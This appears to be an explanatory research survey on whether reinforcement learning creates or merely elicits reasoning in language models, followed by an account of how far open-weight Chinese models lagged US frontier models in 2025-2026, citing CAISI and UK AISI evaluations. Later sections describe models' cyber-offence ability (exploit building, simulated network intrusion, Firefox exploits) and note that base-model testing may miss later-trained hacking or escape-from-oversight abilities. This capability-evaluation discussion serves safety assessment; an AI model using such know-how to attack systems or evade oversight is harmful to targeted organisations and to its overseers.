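C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%. A model's score on a test is its average pass@k over all the problems.

A model that scores higher than another on pass@1 can score lower on pass@k when k is large. Suppose a hypothetical base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems. Training raises the chance to 60% on five of them and lowers it to zero on the other five. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 30%, while pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

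### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, including DAPO and the 7-billion-parameter Dr. GRPO model. On AIME 2024, the trained models scored nearly 30 points higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1). As the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. The pattern was much the same on other mathematics tests, programming problems and mathematics problems with images.

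The group sampled up to 1,024 answers to each AIME problem. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

So many attempts leave room for lucky guesses. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so random guessing would find it within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the base model could occasionally get right without reasoning, which left 18, and read the successful solutions to the hardest of these. The base model solved seven hard problems, at least five of them with a sound argument, and the trained model solved six, four of them with a sound argument. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming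 results, since a program has to pass every test.

The group has weaker evidence for its further claim that training narrows what a model can do. It trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested the model on 821 unseen competition problems.

| Training updates | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 fell by five points over this run. But the group also compared six reinforcement-learning methods, and three matched or slightly exceeded the base model on the same problems. All six slightly exceeded it on MATH500. More consistently, training more than doubled pass@1 without clearly raising pass@256.

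By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 stayed well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, using 512 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at k = 256 the base model scored 61.6% and the trained one 61.4%. Lucky guesses may have helped the base model a little more, since its final answers varied more. The researchers also caution that a limited number of attempts cannot reveal everything a model can produce.

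### Training on one example or on random rewards

Training may need very little information if it mostly brings out existing ability. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, repeated to fill every batch. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one.

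The best-studied example asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could usually do everything except the last step, the cube root of 2,048. The reference answer of 12.8 is slightly wrong, since the root is about 12.7. The model learned to solve the problem within 100 updates, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand, even though a question about a sail is very unlikely to have taught it geometry or number theory.

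Training on a single example also improved a small Llama model. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem can raise scores in physics, chemistry and biology too. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for some examples, much of the gain may come from the model learning to format its answers as expected. That helps users, but it is little evidence of better reasoning.

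A more extreme test is to reward answers at random, so that correct answers earn no more on average than wrong ones. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that this still improved Qwen models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic marking, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

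Memorised test problems may explain part of this. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, while a Llama model did so 3.8% of the time. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) confirms that random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, help the Qwen model on MATH-500 but not the Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers, in which case some of the ability that training brings out would be memory of the test.

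*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that account and reports gains after training on problems that do not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This rules out memorised training problems as the cause, but not memorised test problems. The paper proposes instead that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

Newly generated problems avoid the memorisation issue. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, taken from different points in its original training, on invented arithmetic problems. Copies from early in pre-training barely improved, even with correct rewards. Near the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3. Shortly afterwards, when the developer had begun training the model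 on more carefully chosen data, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

That last result was unstable. Four of the eight runs produced most of the gain, and some later copies of the model lost accuracy on average under random rewards. Still, neither memorised answers nor information in the rewards can explain the successful runs. In another experiment, the group replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

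### How few choices the training changes

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) examined how reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had a base model write solutions and checked at each position whether the trained version ranked a different next token first. Across four pairs of models, this happened at 1% to 4% of positions. Where the two differed, the trained model's top choice was usually the base model's second or third. The trained model's top choice fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of all positions.

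The changes clustered where the base model was uncertain. Akgül and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ π(v) log π(v)

π(v) is the probability the model gives to token v at position t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. It was roughly 8 to 13 times higher at the changed positions than elsewhere.

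They then replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, and accuracy rose to the trained model's level. This result is less informative than it seems, because both models always chose their top token, so copying every difference reproduces the trained model's answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran a better version, in which the base model still sampled its own tokens wherever both models had the same top token. Taking about 4% of tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME.

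However, a small number of changed tokens does not prove that the ability was already there. Most tokens in a solution follow almost automatically from the ones before. Suppose that 100 of an answer's 5,000 tokens are real decisions and that the base model has a 20% chance of making each one correctly. The right choice would always be among the model's most likely options, but the model would make all 100 correctly only about once in 10⁷⁰ attempts. The real odds are much better because many different solutions can be right, but only pass@k measures them directly.

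Akgül and colleagues also used their findings to build a cheaper training method, ReasonMaxxer. The base model attempts 150 problems 20 times each, and the method keeps 50 that the model solves only some of the time. Training makes the model's uncertain choices more likely when they come from correct answers and less likely when they come from wrong ones, while keeping its other choices close to the original. It adjusts only a small LoRA addition to the model. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way cost $5 and raised its average score on six tests from 35.1% to 47.2%. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which the group estimates cost $6,300 to train, averaged 48.5%.

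The group concludes that its method, ReasonMaxxer, matches reinforcement learning at about a thousandth of the cost, but its tests put some of the rival models at a severe disadvantage. The group measured the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero at 6.7% on AIME 2024, against the 48.1% its developers reported, and DeepScaleR at 7.5%, against a reported 43.1%. DeepScaleR's low score may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for a concise solution. ReasonMaxxer therefore matched only the modest gains the group measured for the expensive runs, rather than their full gains.

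### Evidence that training can create ability

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the boundaries of a model's reasoning. The falling pass@256 scores in the table above seem to contradict this, but they come from a short run of about 460,000 answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

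Ordinary models are poorly suited to settling the question because outsiders don't know what their pre-training covered. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by pre-training their own 100-million-parameter models on generated word problems that needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

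On problems of the lengths used in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. But training on longer problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points. It also helped on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed even with 128 attempts. Training on problems that were too easy or much too hard did not produce these gains.

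In a related experiment, the models had learned to solve long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but had seen only two-operation problems in another. If the second setting made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, reinforcement learning could not transfer the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. If larger models behave similarly, a developer would have to remove nearly all text about a subject to stop later training from building on it.

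These experiments suggest that both sides can be right about different problems. Pre-training covers school and contest mathematics heavily, so a base model can often solve such problems given enough attempts, and training only makes it succeed more often. When a problem is slightly beyond what the base model can usually solve, the model occasionally succeeds by combining familiar steps in a new way, and training can build on those successes. When a problem is far beyond that level, the model never succeeds, so it has no successes to learn from.

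Zhang, Neubig and Yue point out that as a model improves, problems that were once too hard become useful for training. A long run with steadily harder problems could therefore take a model well beyond its starting ability, even if each stage extended existing skills only a little. This would fit *ProRL*'s position and explain why short runs on fixed problem sets add so little at high k. The evidence for this reconciliation is still thin, since it comes from very small models that do only arithmetic.

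The distinction also matters somewhat less in practice on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. The training has taught the model no new step, but someone who needs the whole task done can now use the model for it, which was impractical before.

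### How many of the gains are real

Small tests make all of these comparisons less certain. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n problems is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A single run scoring near 50% on AIME's 30 problems has a standard error of √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13 points. Averaging many attempts at each problem removes part of this error, but the error from using only 30 problems remains.

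In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software samples. Scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers could change its AIME score by 8 points.

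The group then retested published models under standard conditions, averaging ten runs on each AIME exam. The table shows accuracy before and after each project's training.

| Training | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 |
| STILL-3 | Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 |
| DeepScaleR | Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
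| Light-R1 | Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 52.3 → 53.0 | 39.0 → 41.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |

Across six mathematics tests, the group found no significant gain for Open-RS, STILL-3 or this version of Light-R1, but confirmed gains for DeepScaleR and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The Dr. GRPO model improved on AIME 2024, though its score of 28.0% was far below the 43.3% its developers had reported, and it did not improve on AIME 2025. Models trained on reasoning traces from a stronger teacher generally kept their gains on AIME 2025.

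The starting scores can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 36.0% on MATH500 before training it on one example. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 51.7% after choosing suitable settings, so about 16 points of the 38-point improvement may have required no training.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured pass@k for k up to 10. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.2 at k = 10, while the gain for a 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's traces for the s1 problems grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points. This supports Yue and colleagues' contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation. But Hochlehnert and colleagues saw no consistent drop below the starting model, another reason to doubt that reinforcement learning generally narrows a model's abilities.

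### What a tester can find in a base model

When an ability is already present, a tester can look for it by making many attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the tester needs

k = log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

attempts, or roughly 3/p. That means about 300 attempts for an ability that appears 1% of the time and 3,000 for one that appears 0.1% of the time. This is affordable when a program can recognise success, as with a test of whether code exploits a software flaw, but much harder in biology, where an expert may have to read every answer.

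Simpler forms of elicitation recover only part of the gain from training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that making Qwen3-4B begin its answers with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain on AIME. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its accuracy by more than half. A sampling method that favours answers to which the base model assigns high probability recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500 in three models, but brought no consistent improvement on AIME. A tester who tried only a few prompts would have badly underestimated what the trained model could do.

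The tester can instead train a copy of the model. Mao and colleagues define a model's reachability as the best average score that training can achieve within fixed limits:

Reach(θ) = max over A of E[ J(A(θ)) ]

θ is the starting model, A is any training method that the budget and rules allow, J is the score of the trained model, and E averages over the randomness of training. In practice a tester can try only a few methods, so the result is a lower bound.

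A model's score before training is a poor guide to its score afterward. Two saved copies of OLMo-2 both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Progress on one task is also weak evidence of progress on another. At one point in pre-training, the same kind of training could bring the model to 97.5% on simple lookup questions but only 8.5% on arithmetic. A tester would therefore have to run a separate training experiment for each dangerous ability.

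Because the open recipes are cheap, an assessor can afford the same training as a small group of imitators. But the assessor also needs access to the weights, or the developer's help, and a set of problems with answers that a program or judge can mark. Even then, a test of the base model can miss abilities that a later group reaches by distilling from a teacher that did not exist at the time, or by training for longer than the assessor did on increasingly difficult problems. In those cases, someone has to test the model again after the new training.

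The evidence that reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing ability comes from tests of open models with up to 32 billion parameters on contest mathematics, short programming problems and mathematics with images. The controlled evidence that it can create ability comes from arithmetic in much smaller models, while distillation has extended models' abilities in contest mathematics. None of these studies tested help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human oversight. Yue and colleagues suggested that the limits they found might be overcome by training a model to act repeatedly in an environment and learn from the results. Hacking and escape also involve acting repeatedly in an environment, so finding no sign of these abilities in a base model would be weak evidence that later training could not produce them.

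## From small copies to near-frontier open models, late 2025 to December 2026

From late 2025 the free models that small groups depended on improved quickly. Three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), released open-weight models only months behind the best American ones. These models took far more resources to develop than the $50 copies, though both involve open weights and reasoning training. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing centre.

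The Chinese companies still have far less computing power than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined.

### The large open-weight models

| Model | Developer | Announced | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 November 2025 | Strongest Chinese model at the time |
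| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Strongest Chinese model CAISI had then tested |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | Probably the strongest open-weight model at the time |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion parameters |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | Same base model as GLM-5.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 October 2026 | 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion active per token |

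CAISI's tests give a rough idea of the progress since R1. On a mock AIME exam, R1 scored 58%, Kimi K2 Thinking 84%, V4 Pro 97% and GLM-5.2 99%. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, the same four models scored 25%, 56%, 74% and 75%. DeepSeek's own figure for R1 was 49%. CAISI usually gets lower scores on this test than other evaluators, probably because it uses different software and limits how much the model can write. Progress was uneven. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Both scored 40% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

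GLM-5.3 resembles the cheap copies, but on a large scale. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model and attributes every improvement to post-training. Kimi K3 needed a much larger model. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes K3 as the result of scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments, whereas R1 stood out for how quickly DeepSeek took up a new kind of model.

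### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time.

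The formula implies that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), differ between two models by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the leading model at the time, at 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, so the same difference in ability produces a gap of only 9 percentage points.

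CAISI expresses the lag in months by finding an earlier American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro is level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both only about two months older. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. Inflated scores alone don't explain it, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond.

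| Test (scores in %) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 95.7 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 39.3 | 70.5 |

The Chinese models come close to GPT-5.5 on the first three tests, which are public and on which most leading models now score highly. They fall far behind on the hacking challenges and on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. On the unpublished questions in ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

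This pattern has at least two possible explanations. One is that developers know the public tests and can prepare for them, deliberately or not, and test questions can leak into training data. The other is that the tests with large gaps are harder, and several require the model to work through a long task with tools. CAISI's results cannot separate the two, because PortBench is both private and hard. Epoch AI provides some independent evidence with a test that developers are unlikely to have prepared for, in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on that test.

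Developers can also choose which results to publish, while CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing how V4 Pro did. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6. Moonshot published 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

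### Objections to the official tests

Outsiders cannot inspect CAISI's private tests, so they cannot tell whether the tasks are fair or happen to suit American models. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China in AI. Committing to the tests in advance prevents it from picking unfavourable results afterwards, but does not show that it chose a balanced set of tests.

CAISI counted abstract reasoning as one of five equally weighted subjects when it tested V4 Pro, but left it out when it tested GLM-5.2 two months later. Since V4 Pro had done badly on that subject, the apparent improvement from eight months to six may be partly due to this change. The formula also reduces a model's ability to one number, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking gets an intermediate score that doesn't accurately describe either ability.

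Test settings also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10% when CAISI did not use the prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI gave every model the same generic software for tasks that involve tools, which makes the comparison even but may not show each model's best performance.

A different bias affects any method that records when models first cross a threshold. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross has often had a lucky result. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so luck is more likely to favour closed models and make the lag look longer. A commenter on the post cites two results from outside the US government that nevertheless suggest a long lag. METR found that Kimi K2 succeeded half the time on tasks that take humans about an hour, on a par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about nine months older.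 The commenter put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2.

### Why one model can have several lags

The estimates for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 range from two months to more than seven.

| Basis of comparison | DeepSeek V4 Pro (months) | GLM-5.2 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's chosen tests | About 2 | Not stated |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | About 8 | About 6 |
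| CAISI, cyber only | Not stated | About 4 |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 | Just under 7 |

The second row comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which finds the earliest closed model with the same score as the open model on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By that measure, the lag had peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The last two rows come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's counterpart to CAISI.

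The measured lag also depends on how testers count time. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* covers January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The time since that date is the day's lag, and the final figure is the average of these daily lags.

Suppose a closed model appears on 1 January, a clearly better one follows on 1 March, and an open-weight model matches the January one on 1 April. Matching release dates gives a lag of three months. Epoch AI's method gives about one month on 1 April, because it counts from the release of the better closed model on 1 March. That figure then grows every day until the next good open-weight release. Epoch AI also treats statistical ties as equality, which shortens the measured lag further. Its average of four months is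 therefore compatible with CAISI's six to eight, and the difference between them is not evidence of a trend.

In Epoch AI's own series, the average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so its figures don't show the gap steadily narrowing. For Chinese models, open or closed, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* suggests that the lag varies so much because a leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. R1 was one such case, arriving about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

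All of these methods measure the lag from public releases. If a leading company delays a model, it shrinks even though the company's followers have not sped up. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American companies were slowing releases over security risks.

### The lag in hacking ability

For safety, the lag in cyber ability matters more than an average that includes contest mathematics. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind in cyber ability. AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

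UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. The institute also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The institute considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan.

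The institute did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably slightly underestimated their capabilities. These models were also much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as 71 V4 Pro runs. As with pass@k, many cheap attempts can partly make up for a low success rate, but only if the model can sometimes complete the task.

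UK AISI made its 4-to-7-month estimate before any open-weight model had matched the advances of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. It warned that it could not use the estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared his estimate with the release ten weeks later of Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, as evidence of how fast a lead can shrink.

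Kimi K3's general scores poorly predicted its hacking ability. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tries to build an attack from it.

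| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Attacks that could run any code on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models completed it in six or seven. The test network has no active defenders, and its designers built in a path to the end. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. They called their assessment preliminary because the way they had to run Kimi K3 limited them to a few tests, and they did not estimate how many months it trails the closed models.

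GLM-5.3 followed three weeks later. On Z.ai's own tests it scored 84.5% at finding known security flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did much worse at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on that test in July. The two testers probably used different settings, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but it is large, and it came in two months without a new base model. Z.ai says the cyber ability emerged during post-training. Davidson and colleagues had warned about this kind of late gain in 2023, and this one is in a skill that matters directly for safety.

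Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed models. In a separate experiment, Epoch used GLM-5.3 to exploit the gap between when a Firefox security fix is published and when users receive it. The model produced working attacks for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each, so a model that trails by half a year can still be dangerous.

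### How close the autumn models came

Observers disagreed widely about how far Kimi K3 lagged the leading American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of a lag of six to eight months, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the new gap at a couple of weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated at least four months and most likely six. He thought K3's post-training was closer to the frontier than its pre-training, and noted that Moonshot ran every benchmark at maximum effort, a setting at which K3 usually used many more tokens than the American models did.

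The official cyber tests support the longer estimate for hacking. They provide little evidence about writing or everyday programming, where Kimi K3 may have been closer to the frontier.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an earlier American model, which it does not name. The article also puts Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. Both figures can be true because the leading models had improved in the meantime. The estimate involves neither CAISI nor UK AISI, so it is weaker evidence than the estimates for the summer models.

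### The dispute over distillation

American companies and officials attribute much of this progress to distillation from American models. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. The accusation began with R1. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* article that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although its base model was trained on web pages that may include AI-written text.

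By 2026 the dispute had reached governments. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing specific. The same month, China's commerce ministry replied publicly that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

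The most detailed public evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents. Reuters also found companies selling software to automate distillation, and government documents encouraging it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

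These documents show that the practice is widespread and open, but they are much weaker evidence about the flagship models. The named projects trained small or mid-sized models, and some used teacher models that were no longer among the best. A company that was secretly collecting answers from Claude or GPT-5.6 to train a flagship would be unlikely to describe it in a paper or patent.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to Interconnects, distillation played at most a relatively small part in Kimi K3. Mowshowitz calls the model "somewhat distilled". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its weak results at building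 exploits. This could be because American services often block requests for working attacks, so a company relying on those services would collect few examples.

The small experiments of 2025 make both positions plausible. Even modest copying can help a capable model a great deal, but it cannot supply the computing power to pre-train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and reinforcement learning can work without a teacher model. Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies time and money, but the public evidence does not show that it was the main cause of their progress.

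### The crackdown and the chip rule

Two changes in the autumn of 2026 made it harder for Chinese developers to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic became better at detecting and blocking distillation. Then, on 19 November, a US Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. Earlier rules had restricted which chips companies could import into China, but not their use of chips elsewhere. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the companies as under pressure from both the American government and their American rivals.

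The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites anonymous sources on the effects on two of them. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed that date partly because of the stronger safeguards against distillation. The chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

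These accounts are the best evidence yet that the flagship models depend on American teacher models, but the evidence is weak. Only one unnamed person linked Z.ai's delay to distillation, and large training runs can fall behind for many reasons. Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access, which had not happened by late November. The two restrictions also arrived close together, so any slowdown in 2027 will be hard to attribute to either one.

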